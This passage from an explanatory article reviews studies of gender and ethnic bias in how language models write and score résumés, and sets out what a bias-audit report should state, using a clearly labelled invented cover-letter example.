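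A simple word-count classifier could still predict whether the original name was male or female. Its AUC was 0.900 for résumés by GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The strongest predictor was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the equivalent "Fachmann", and Gemini more often used "Profi". The classifiers could barely distinguish German from Turkish names, with an AUC between 0.50 and 0.54.

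This signal comes from the models' writing, not from the applicants, and it depends on a few words. The neutralising step merged "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" but kept "Fachkraft" separate, so merging all three might remove much of the leakage. Leininger and colleagues didn't test embeddings or hiring decisions, but their result gives job seekers a reason to leave their name out when they ask a chatbot to write a résumé.

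Two studies did measure decisions, using résumés without names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then made variants of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with women or men, for a total of 4,100 résumés including the originals. Language models identified ethnicity and gender with F1 scores above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. The listed languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while the models inferred gender mostly from activities and hobbies.

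Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, point out that the Singapore study always removed languages last, so it never tested the other clues alone. They wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. A short section about community work and interests contained clues to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open models identified the intended group 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but for the faintest clues their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%. Deleting the languages line therefore doesn't hide ethnicity, and a test that uses only explicit clues can't distinguish the models.

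The two studies disagree about the effect on decisions:

| | Singapore | Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 18, commercial and open | 9, open |
| Base résumés | Deliberate small weaknesses | Met every mandatory requirement |
| Result from scoring | Group gap of 6.3 percentage points in reaching the top score | Score gaps below 0.13 points out of 100 |
| Result from pairs, ties allowed | Group gap of 6.5 percentage points in win rate | At least 94% ties in seven of nine models |

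The Singapore gaps come from prompts that didn't ask for an explanation. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst of eight groups, averaged over models. Random variation alone would produce some gap. But the order of the groups was similar across models, with Chinese men usually near the top and Indian and Malay groups near the bottom, and random variation between models wouldn't produce that.

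The order could still reflect the chosen hobbies instead of ethnicity or gender, since an employer might value a robotics club. So Tan and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the languages, and the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models they tested. This is better evidence, although Mandarin can be useful in Singapore even when an advertisement doesn't ask for it.

The Singapore study's method of counting top scores also magnifies small differences. A group succeeded on a job only if one of its résumés matched the highest score among all 41 versions, so a single point could decide the result. On average, a group succeeded on about 30% of the jobs, whereas ideal treatment would give every group 100%. Most of that shortfall reflects the models' reaction to irrelevant text, and only the 6.3-point gap measures differences between groups.

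Sydney's shortlisting test, on the other hand, could hardly have detected a bias, because most models recommended every applicant and so treated all groups the same. The scores are more informative and suggest that any effect common to the nine models was tiny. The studies used different models, résumés and ethnic clues, so their results don't contradict each other.

Chen and Xiao also show how a test can create an apparent bias. When models couldn't declare a tie, they appeared to select résumés from the other groups at only 0.39 times the Anglo rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. The gap disappeared when ties were allowed. Without ties, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and they preferred résumés with extra text even when that text had nothing to do with ethnicity.

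They call the 0.39 ratio spurious, but some hiring tools have to pick one candidate. In those tools, a preference that appears only under forced choice can still keep someone from getting a job.

### What a report should state

A reader should be able to tell which system was tested, on what, and how large the effect was compared with noise. The entries below describe an invented test of a system that scores cover letters.

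| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 pairs from 80 templates, five per template. Names and pronouns differ. Two people read every template in both versions. |
| Direction | Average paired difference from 300 other pairs, with different names and templates. |
| Layer | Final output of the embedding model, version 2.1, with mean pooling and the "document" label, scaled to length 1. |
| Collection | Letters for 12 office jobs, with the same mix of jobs for women and men. In the employer's real letters, 60% reveal gender. |
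| Output | Women's versions score 0.02 lower (95% interval 0.005 to 0.035), with an overall average of 0.55. At a cutoff that 2.3% of women pass, their rate is 0.79 times the men's. |
| Noise baseline | Average absolute gap of 0.08 for gender, 0.03 for a changed street name and 0 for identical reruns. |
| Limits | Covers names and pronouns in English letters, not career breaks, dialect or later versions of the model. |

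The entry for the layer needs to cover every step from the text to the score. An early version of Kong's code left out the model's last step, a projection to 128 numbers. Restoring it raised the average score change in one test from 3.7% to 11.5% and moved the model from the least name-sensitive of five neural search models to the second most, although the encoder's weights were the same.

The report should also include any threshold for an acceptable gap and note that the testers chose it before seeing the results. Yashwant and colleagues recommend this because testers could otherwise adjust the threshold until the system passes. They also recommend naming the disadvantaged group, since "biased towards men" doesn't identify who was harmed.

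The conclusion should be limited to what the test measured. The invented test supports the conclusion that changing female names and pronouns to male ones raised scores by 0.02 on average in these letters. It doesn't show how many women the employer has turned down because of the system, which also depends on who applied, how many interviews were available and whether recruiters followed the scores.
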